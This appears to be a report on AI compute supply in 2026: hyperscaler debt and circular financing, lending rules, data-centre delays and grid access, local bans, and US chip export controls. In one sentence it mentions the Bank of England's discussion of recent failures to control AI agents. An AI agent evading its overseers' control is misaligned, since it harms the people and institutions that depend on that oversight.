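On 26 November the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, estimated hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting both their existing debt and their future commitments. It also chose different firms. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, but not Nvidia or Broadcom.

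The difference in debt explains most of the gap. In a speech in Milan on 16 November, Fed governor Michael Barr said he expected the Fed's seven firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets before the end of 2026. Adding that to the Fed's $3 trillion gives nearly $4 trillion. The match is partly luck, because adding SpaceX raises the total while dropping the two chip companies lowers it.

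The two central banks' bond figures look further apart. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, or about 8% of investment-grade issuance. The Fed's 31% covers more AI borrowers and measures their share of a narrower market that excludes financial companies.

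### When a supplier finances its customer

Circular financing is another name for supplier finance, in which a firm funds its own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money renting chips from a neocloud, and the neocloud uses the rent to buy more chips from the chipmaker. The chipmaker gets its money back as sales and owns a stake in the developer, but that stake is worth little unless the developer eventually finds enough paying customers.

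Barr said that large cloud firms and GPU makers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). He said these stakes are small compared with the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the companies that receive the money.

Whether such an investment adds compute depends on how scarce chips are. If the chipmaker has spare production capacity, the investment can help it sell chips that it would not otherwise have made. If other customers would have bought every chip anyway, the investment mostly determines who gets them. Nvidia's newest chips were probably closer to the second case in 2026, so Nvidia's choice of investments, along with price and government rules, influenced who could expand.

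A chipmaker can also help a customer borrow by guaranteeing the resale value of the chips that secure the loan. GPU makers often do this, according to Fan Zhijing's (2026) Chinese summary of the Fed's report for the news outlet Yicai. According to the data firm MacroMicro, Nvidia is working with investment firms including Apollo, KKR and Brookfield to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital, and will guarantee up to 25% of residual value on some projects.

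Nvidia's guarantee could change lending a good deal if it covers losses of up to 25% of the chips' original cost. In the earlier CoreWeave example, with a 90% advance rate and chips that lost 34% of their value each year, the loan balance exceeded the chips' value by at most 10% of their original cost. The guarantee would cover that gap. A neocloud that could borrow 90% of the cost instead of 70% would need a third as much of its own money per chip.

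Nvidia would probably have to pay on its guarantees when it could least afford to, because resale values fall when demand for compute is weak, and its new sales would then be weak too. Its largest guarantee, signed on 17 August, covers up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is due to rent capacity. Nvidia must pay if a specified tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes, though the maximum declines over 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors left this guarantee out of its total for the seven firms because Nvidia signed it after the mid-2026 accounts. Including it nearly doubles the total, to $220 billion.

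The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Barr warned that investors who cannot tell where the risk lies may sell more heavily when market sentiment changes. Hedge funds could add to the selling because their borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and heavy losses could force them to sell quickly.

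### Capital requirements and loan limits

A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, which costs more than deposits. Suppose the requirement on loans secured on chips doubles from 10% to 20%, and shareholders expect a return eight percentage points higher than the bank pays on its other funding. The bank must then charge about 0.8 percentage points more interest on those loans.

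Supervisors could instead tell banks to lend a smaller share of the equipment's cost. The next table compares the two measures for a neocloud with $3 billion of its own to invest. It uses the $50,000 chip from the CoreWeave example, with 20% depreciation, a 7.5% interest rate on the loan and a 16% cost of capital for the neocloud's own money.

| Rule | Capital cost per GPU-hour | Chips the neocloud can buy |
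|---|---|---|
| No change, 70% advance rate | $2.45 | 200,000 |
| Capital requirement doubled | $2.50 | 200,000 |
| Advance rate cut to 60% | $2.52 | 150,000 |

Both measures add only a few cents to the cost of a GPU-hour. If the 2% cost increase from the capital requirement applied to all supply, total capacity would fall by about 1.4% at a supply elasticity of 3 and 0.3% at 0.2, assuming a demand elasticity of 1. But the lower advance rate cuts the neocloud's purchases by a quarter, because its own money runs out sooner. Guidance to lenders can therefore work much like a quota on chips for a firm that has trouble raising money.

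The Fed can already use its annual stress test to raise capital requirements for banks with large AI exposures. The test estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, said on 16 November that its staff had begun modelling AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment. If the Fed added a collapse in AI rents and chip values to the test, banks that lend heavily against chips would probably need more capital.

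The Bank of England, by contrast, proposes reducing banks' capital requirements. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that this could let UK banks lend another £175 billion. The change covers bank lending as a whole, but some of the extra credit could go to data centres.

### Limits on concentration, and disclosure

US rules already stop the largest banks from lending more than a quarter of their core capital to one borrower. A bank with $200 billion of core capital could lend $50 billion to a single company, so the limit rarely affects an ordinary data-centre loan. Circular financing also makes such limits harder to apply, because a neocloud, a property developer and a special-purpose vehicle may look like three separate borrowers when all depend on rent from OpenAI.

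A limit on a bank's total lending for AI would be much stricter. Suppose supervisors made the largest banks cut their exposure by a tenth, or about $100 billion. If all of that money had financed 70% of the cost of campuses like the $8.2 billion one Van Nieuwerburgh priced, about 17 campuses would lose their loans. The effect would be smaller in practice, because much of the exposure is to utilities and large technology firms, and other lenders would replace some of the loans. The banks would choose which borrowers to drop, and would probably drop a company that leases a data center to a start-up before they dropped Microsoft.

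Disclosure would affect supply less directly. If hyperscalers and chipmakers had to publish who depends on each guarantee and when it must be paid, lenders could charge more for fragile projects and less for sound ones. Total borrowing might hardly change in a boom. Disclosure would help most in a downturn, when lenders could keep financing sound projects instead of withdrawing from all of them.

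So far, supervisors have done more to measure risks and warn about them than to restrict lending. Barr advised banks to keep monitoring their exposure to trading partners with large positions in AI. The Bank of England is running an exercise to learn how private lenders and investors would behave in a downturn, and plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027. Barr also gave a reason for restraint, saying he was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom remains limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital.

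### Lenders and builders outside the supervisors' reach

Bank rules affect only part of the financing. Companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the $680 billion, and they can sell bonds directly to investors. The five largest cloud firms also earned about $575 billion of operating cash flow in 2025. A limit on bank lending would hardly slow Alphabet or Microsoft, and they could buy the chips that a neocloud could no longer afford.

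Lenders other than banks already hold much of the riskier debt. They include high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private credit funds and business development companies (investment funds that lend mostly to smaller firms). The Fed can still influence some of these lenders indirectly, because banks lend to private credit funds and provide funding lines to special-purpose vehicles.

That indirect influence has failed before. In 2013 US regulators discouraged banks from lending to companies already heavily in debt. Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Kim, Plosser and Santos later found that non-bank lenders took over much of this lending and borrowed more from banks to fund it. AI lending could also move to non-bank lenders, foreign banks or state-owned funds unless supervisors in several countries tightened their rules together.

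Even a strict lending rule would be a poor way to control dangerous uses of AI. The Bank of England's report discusses recent failures to control AI agents, but treats them as a threat to the operations of banks and markets. Credit supervisors, like CoreWeave's lenders, care more about repayment than about how the chips are used, so they may treat a university's harmless research cluster as a bad risk.

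A financial crash could make compute cheaper. After the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, many companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and new owners sold the cable's capacity at low prices. Chips age much faster than cable, so any period of cheap compute would probably be shorter. Barr said that the large cloud companies' cumulative spending and borrowing had not yet exceeded the totals from the telecommunications boom.

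If strict lending rules shifted chips from neoclouds to hyperscalers, officials who wanted to inspect or license data centres would have fewer operators to deal with.

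## What holds up a data centre once the money is there

Even Microsoft and Alphabet, which can pay for a new data centre without a bank loan, have to wait for chips, electricity and permission to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the cost of that wait. Its financial model, produced for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, covers an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre from construction to the end of its life. This data centre is half the size of the campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced at $8.2 billion.

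### What a year's delay costs

In the Carnegie model, a hyperscaler pays for the site out of its own cash flow and fills it with Nvidia Blackwell chips. The site reaches full capacity a year after the first chips start running, operates for twelve years and replaces its chips every four. The chips are busy 70% of the time and earn $10 an hour at first, then less each year as newer chips appear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues subtract costs and taxes, add a resale value of eight times average yearly operating profit, and discount everything at about 6% a year above inflation.

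They repeat the calculation for Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. Each result is the average of two cases. In one, the site burns gas to make its own electricity until the grid connection is ready, and in the other it waits for the grid.

The US site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table gives the loss in value from several changes.

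| Change to the US site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State withdraws its usual tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Price of on-site gas turbines doubles | $168 million |

Discounting can account for almost all of the cost of a one-year delay. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of about $570 million. The loss grows with the return a company requires, so a neocloud that needs 10% above inflation would lose about 9% of the site's value, compared with 5.5% for the hyperscaler.

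Borrowers also risk missing their lenders' deadlines. CoreWeave can draw on its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 only until June 2027, so a site delayed past that date would need new money, perhaps on worse terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that delays can end a deal or force companies to renegotiate it.

A delay costs even more if the servers have already arrived. Builders usually take delivery near the end of construction, and the Carnegie model assumes that a later opening means a later purchase. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that servers and networking for 100 megawatts cost about $2.8 billion. If that equipment lost 20 to 34% of its value in a year, as in the CoreWeave examples, keeping it in a warehouse for a year would mean a loss of $560 million to $950 million.

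Demand matters even more than speed. A lasting 5% rise in revenue increases the US site's value by about 8.5%, so a lasting rise of roughly 3% would make up for a year's delay. GPU rents rose by far more than 3% in 2026.

### Twenty-four months in the United States, 42 in Germany

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time to power at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE figure excludes any delay from the war in Iran. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. An American developer has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Germany has one of Europe's most congested grids, and some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium instead.

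The US figure is the average of 18 months for a site with its own gas power and 30 months for one that waits for the grid. Some projects go much faster. OpenAI started up the first 147 megawatts of its campus in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

These differences are large enough to change where a company builds. The same data centre is worth about 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States, mostly because it opens sooner. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall from second place among the ten countries to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

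The estimates for individual countries are rough. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from 20 large projects in Epoch AI's database, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to each figure because queues have grown and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. For most other countries, they had only a few comparable projects and relied heavily on judgement, and they describe their confidence in those timelines as moderate to low.

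They also warn that the model is more reliable for trends than for any single dollar figure, since much of the relevant information is private. Revenue is the least certain part. The model assumes the same revenue in every country, although cloud prices in South Korea are 23% higher, and it assumes that later generations of chips will be as profitable as the first. It also discounts cash flows year by year, so an extra month of delay can push a chip purchase into the next year and make the site appear more valuable. The three-month figure in the table is therefore less reliable than the one-year figure.

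The 24 months usually start when a company announces a project, by which time it normally has a permit. They therefore exclude most of the time a developer spends finding land and persuading a county council, and any delay from a moratorium would be on top of the 24 months.

### Chips, packaging and memory

The Abilene campus had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips for a little over 200 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site needs somewhat fewer than 50,000. At its 2026 pace, Amazon installs that many in roughly a week. For the largest buyers, filling one more building mostly depends on which site they send the next delivery to.

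The world's total supply of AI chips is harder to increase. Each finished chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If factories can make processors for 100 chips, memory for 80 and packaging for 90, they can finish only 80 chips. A higher price for processors will not increase that number until someone expands memory production.

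Few firms make the memory and do the packaging, and new competitors are slow to appear because, as the OECD explains, many parts of the supply chain require a lot of capital and technical skill and favour large producers. The Economist expected the memory shortage to last at least three more years, which is longer than the full time to power in the United States in the Carnegie model.

Until then, suppliers allocate much of their output through long contracts. The OECD notes that strategic partnerships and exclusive arrangements may shape who gets critical inputs. A builder with new funding but no established relationship with Nvidia could offer a high price and still wait behind customers who ordered earlier.

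### Transformers and turbines

Transformers lower the high voltage at which electricity travels long distances to one a data centre can use. Buyers in North America now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five. Before the pandemic, the average wait was one year. Manufacturers build each large transformer to order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame the longer waits on a shortage of skilled workers, uncertainty about tariffs and the industry's history of booms and busts, which discourages manufacturers from expanding.

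A builder can avoid part of the wait for the grid by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. Getting this equipment takes one to two years in the United States. The energy research firm Cleanview found that the developers of about 30% of planned US data centres expect to use on-site power.

On-site gas is the clearest case in which spending more gets a data centre running sooner. If using it opens a site a year earlier, the builder gains about $550 million, while doubling the price of turbines adds $168 million in costs. The builder could pay around four times the usual price for turbines and still gain, ignoring the extra cost of fuel and maintenance.

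But other builders can make the same calculation. Large turbines, of about 50 megawatts or more, take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. A builder that bids high for a large turbine mostly takes it from another customer. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, though their supply is tightening too.

On-site gas turbines also need air permits because they pollute. xAI ran turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Tennessee before officials issued formal air permits, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that many other builders could do the same. Most operators treat on-site gas as temporary because it costs more than grid power and becomes hard to manage at sites that draw gigawatts.

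### Who rations access to the grid

A developer who wants grid power asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers study whether the new demand would overload lines or substations, and the developer then waits for any upgrades. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator plans the wider network. The largest operator is PJM, which covers Washington, DC, and 13 states, from New Jersey to part of Illinois. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the regional operators, while the states regulate local utilities and what they charge households.

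New power plants also have to wait for grid connections. In 2024, projects above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval and then took another 35 months to start operating. Texas connects new plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. It lets them start before all network upgrades are finished and requires them to cut output when lines would otherwise overload.

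Some of the demand in the queues is not real, because developers ask for power in several places and build in only one. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. A fee therefore shortens the queue without adding any power lines. It also favours cash-rich companies, which can afford deposits at several sites.

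Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest letting companies trade their places in the queue for grid connections. They estimate that opening a year earlier is worth up to $5.5 million per megawatt, so an AI developer could outbid almost anyone. Price would then decide who connects first. But the gains would go to whoever had joined the queue early, including speculators who never meant to build.

Data centres could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimates that the US and EU grids could take another 110 gigawatts of data centres if the centres reduced their demand 1% of the time. Operators could use batteries during those hours, postpone some work or move it to another region.

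US rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid are changing quickly. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to reform or justify theirs (Industrial Info Resources, *FERC to RTOs*). The orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data*), but David LaCerte of FERC said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

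PJM wanted new data centres to bring their own power, and its plan would have let it cut electricity to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approves the proposal, a faster review will not shorten the wait for transformers.

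### Capacity auctions when equipment is scarce

PJM also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants for promising to be available in a future year. A high auction price is supposed to persuade investors to build more plants, but PJM caps the price to protect customers. The auction for 2027/28 fell 6,623 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement. Large users, nearly all of them data centres, had added more than 5,000 megawatts of demand.

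In *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints*, Liu and Mays (2026) model what happens when there are too few turbines and transformers to fill such a gap. Two neighbouring markets, based on PJM and New York, share the limited equipment. Developers decide how many power plants to build, and data-centre companies decide how much new demand to connect. Liu and Mays compare PJM's capped price with a price that reflects the estimated cost of power cuts.

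| New power plants in both markets | Capped price per megawatt-month | New data-centre demand in PJM, capped price | Uncapped price per megawatt-month | New data-centre demand in PJM, uncapped price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,311 MW | $8,250 | 3,590 MW | $10,148 | 3,280 MW |
| 4,156 MW | $8,250 | 3,590 MW | $15,488 | 2,372 MW |
| 831 MW | $8,250 | 3,590 MW | $23,040 | 1,105 MW |

In each row, developers use all the equipment at either price, so they build the same number of power plants. The price affects who gets the electricity. Under the cap, data centres connect 3,590 megawatts however severe the shortage, and everyone faces a higher risk of power cuts. Without the cap, the price discourages some data centres from connecting, which leaves more power for existing customers.

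As Liu and Mays acknowledge, this result follows from the assumption that no price can increase the supply of equipment. That assumption is reasonable for the next year or two, because manufacturers have already sold most of what they can make in that time. Over five or ten years, high prices should lead them to expand, and might keep some old power plants open in the meantime.

The model probably also overestimates how many AI data centres a high price would discourage. In the model, a connection is worth at most $29,260 per megawatt-month to a data centre, a figure Liu and Mays set so that the model would match PJM's auction prices. The Carnegie site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $2 million per megawatt. Even the highest price in the table is about 1% of that revenue. A developer might still leave if it had a good alternative site, but otherwise it would pay.

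Without the cap, existing customers would have to pay more too, which helps explain why it exists. At a moderate level of scarcity, removing it would transfer about $820 million a month from PJM's customers to the owners of existing power plants.

A duty on data centres to supply their own power keeps the cap but still makes new users face the cost of scarce equipment. In the model, it makes no difference until the shortage is severe. In the last row of the table, a full duty cuts new data-centre demand in PJM from 3,590 to 831 megawatts, because each data centre must match its demand with a new plant. Society gains about $39 million a month overall, but the data centres take every turbine, so the neighbouring market does not build the 203 megawatts of new plants it otherwise would have.

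Liu and Mays also test a rule that rewards data centres for agreeing to cut their demand by a fifth in an emergency. It brings gains of $6 million to $20 million a month, before subtracting the cost of interrupting the computing, and helps even in a mild shortage. However, the operator must be able to trust the promise. Under PJM's current penalties, a company that overstated its flexibility would expect to pay about $1,200 per megawatt-year and save $99,000.

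### The local votes of November 2026

A developer with chips and a grid connection still needs somewhere to build. On 3 November 2026, voters chose the side that favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| What voters did | Measures |
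|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards a project | 6 |

Ohio, where Meta is building its Prometheus campus, accounted for 21 of these 40 results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December.

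The results are strong evidence of opposition in these places but weaker evidence of opposition nationwide. Many measures reach a ballot because opponents have already organised, and a town that welcomes a data centre has less reason to vote on it. Nine of the 40 results were also non-binding.

Moratoria are more widespread. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia counted more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states in early November. Local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September. They most commonly last one year, though councils can often extend them, as Baltimore County did in September, for another year (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

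New York has the first statewide moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July that pauses permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while the state writes new rules, according to Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*. The order would stop the Carnegie site. In early December, Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported that a bill setting stringent rules for data centres was also on its way to Hochul.

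According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some governments now act before any developer has arrived. A developer can therefore no longer avoid opposition just by keeping a project quiet until it has bought the land.

### Bills, water and land

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters' main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these concerns, which Black environmental organisers have fought for years.

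Residents have evidence for their concern about bills. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, compared areas near AI data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. Wholesale electricity prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected part of PJM, and places near the data centres had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 additional power cut a year. Companies rarely reveal when and where they train a model, so the study relied mostly on release dates. Household bills also rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices, because they include the cost of the network.

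*On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) explains why existing electricity customers tend to lose at first. Power plants take years to build, so a large new user competes for a fixed supply and pushes up the price for everyone. In the paper's model, existing customers recover the loss later only if the data centre pays for the new capacity it needs and cannot use its bargaining power to win special terms.

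The objections about water and land depend more on the site. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. That much water would supply about 1,700 American households at 300 gallons a day each. Under this rule, the Carnegie site's electricity use would be enough to require a vote.

Developers reply that they will cover their own costs. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge not to pass the cost of powering their data centres on to other customers. Crampes and Estache noted that month that nobody yet knew how the pledge would work in practice. On-site power could help the companies keep it, since Golden and colleagues found that data centres with their own generation did not harm local power quality in the same way. But on-site turbines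 would bring pollution closer to the neighbours.

Supporters of building also point to construction spending, jobs and tax revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a general halt would give up the benefits of AI and leave its development to authoritarian countries. They advise communities to negotiate better terms instead of blocking projects, and governments not to spend public money on an industry that is already so profitable. Residents could use the Carnegie figures to make the same point about tax breaks, because state incentives are worth $338 million to the US site and its owner would gain more than that from opening a year sooner.

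### What a ban or a fee would change

A local ban is the clearest case of regulation governing supply, because a developer who offers 10% more still cannot build. It has much less effect on national capacity as long as other places allow construction. The United States has more than 35,000 county, city and township governments, so 300 moratoria cover a small share of them. But bans matter more in places with spare power, enough land and good network connections, because only some places have all three. A developer who has to move may also need to start again in another utility's queue.

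Congress has mostly not changed who makes these decisions. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December to speed up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter points out that data centres typically need no federal permit, so the law will help power plants more than data centres blocked by a county that refuses to rezone farmland.

A one-year moratorium could cost the owner of the Carnegie site about $550 million, and no one would receive that money. A reliable decision three months sooner would save the developer $178 million, and a county that offered one could in principle ask for a large part of that saving and spend it on water pipes or lower bills. Perry, Ohio, has taken a step in this direction by requiring financial guarantees from large data-centre developers that want certain tax incentives. Residents who object to the noise, the pollution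 or AI itself may not want such a bargain at any price, and a full ban rules it out.

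## US rules on chips in overseas data centres

A developer who cannot get power or planning permission in the United States can build abroad, but must then get chips to that country. Companies need US government permission to send advanced AI chips to some countries and customers, even though most of the chips are made in Taiwan. US law covers the chips because their makers rely on American designs, software or equipment. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended these controls to many cases in which a foreign company only rents the chips.

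### How an export licence works

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and sometimes its intended use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200's TPP is about 36,000.

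Country Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company needs a licence to buy these chips if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is. For example, an H100 can go to a Japanese firm in Tokyo without a licence, but not to a Chinese firm's Tokyo subsidiary. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that this requirement dates from November 2023.

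When a shipment needs a licence, officials decide under a stated policy, such as a presumption of denial, where the applicant has to show why its case is an exception, or case-by-case review, where officials weigh each application with no initial presumption. According to the law firm Covington (2026), applications for Chinese-owned companies mostly face a presumption of denial, but since January 2026 some chips with a TPP below 21,000 have had case-by-case review. The H100 is below that threshold and the B200 is well above it.

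A lender will care more about how officials decide licence applications than about whether a licence is required. If officials approve nearly every application, the requirement mostly means paperwork and a few months' wait, but if they refuse most, no bank will lend against chips that may never arrive.

### Country quotas in 2025

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could import chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could import almost none, and most other countries received a quota. The law firm Perkins Coie puts the quota at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which a government could double by giving the United States certain assurances.

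The quota limited quantity directly, and faster chips would soon have made it much tighter. A 100-megawatt site like the one in the Carnegie model holds somewhat fewer than 50,000 Blackwell chips. At a TPP of 36,000 per chip, one such site would have taken up about all of a country's doubled quota.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally repealed and replaced the rule 18 months later.

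### The rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) keeps most of that reasoning but bases the controls on who will rent the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Officials decide these applications case by case. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high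 probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who the data centre's customers will be.

The requirement also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, its owner or operator would then need a licence, even if someone else imported the chips.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because US officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on from there. It exempts companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments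 that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Some press accounts mix up the dates. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days, but the rule gives that period only to data centres that already served Chinese or other D:5 customers. The table follows the rule and the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to it, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

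| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The government releases the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, including for the five countries |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for certain shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that already served D:5 or Macau customers |

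A data centre that misses the February deadline but keeps its Chinese customers will "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily take back chips that are already in Malaysia, so its main leverage over the operator is the power to block future deliveries. That threat is serious for a company that plans to expand or replace its chips every four years, but weaker for one willing to run old chips until they fail.

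### What counts as significant

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the Carnegie site, 330 B200s would be less than 1% of the total and draw less than a megawatt. A data centre therefore needs a licence long before Chinese customers make up much of its business.

The threshold still allows a small AI developer a useful amount of computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips comparable to the H100 to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. A cluster of 750 H100s could supply that in about five months, for $7.6 million at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. Leading models now need far more computing, so a developer within the threshold could repeat a 2024 training run like DeepSeek's but would have little capacity to compete with today's leading models.

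A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a single system. Ten separately owned sites would probably not count as linked. They would be of little use for one large training run, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but they could serve a finished model to users quite well. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use, which fits its stated purpose of preventing Chinese companies from training advanced models on US chips.

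Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products in an online shop or the posts in a social media feed, are exempt. However, a GPU that ranks videos can also train a language model. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the exemption depends on reporting and checks on customers. Those checks have to distinguish one kind of computation from another, which is harder than finding out who is paying.

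### The parent company's address

The next table applies the rules to five buyers of B200s.

| Buyer and use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, in Malaysia, for local customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| A Malaysian neocloud, in the same town, for the same customers | Yes |
| The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| A Japanese neocloud, in Japan, for local customers | No |
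| The same Japanese neocloud, renting 1,000 B200s to a Chinese company | Yes, with case-by-case review |

Even if the Malaysian neocloud and Microsoft had identical buildings, chips and customers, only the neocloud would have to wait for a US licence. The building and power connection for a 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If they sit unused for six months while the owner waits for a licence, and the owner's cost of capital is 10%, the delay costs about $130 million.

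The risk of losing permission later also raises the price of a loan. Suppose a lender wants an average return of 7.5%, and believes there is a 10% chance each year that a licensing problem stops the business. If it does, the lender recovers 80% of its money by selling the chips elsewhere. The interest rate i then has to satisfy

0.9 × (1 + i) + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.075

which gives i of about 10.6%, or three percentage points more than a borrower without the risk would pay. In the CoreWeave example, with a loan for 70% of a $50,000 chip and the owner's own money at 16%, this raises the capital cost of a GPU-hour from $2.45 to $2.62. That 7% disadvantage is bearable when chips are scarce. The more likely problem, as in the other cases, is a lender who refuses to advance anything until the licence arrives.

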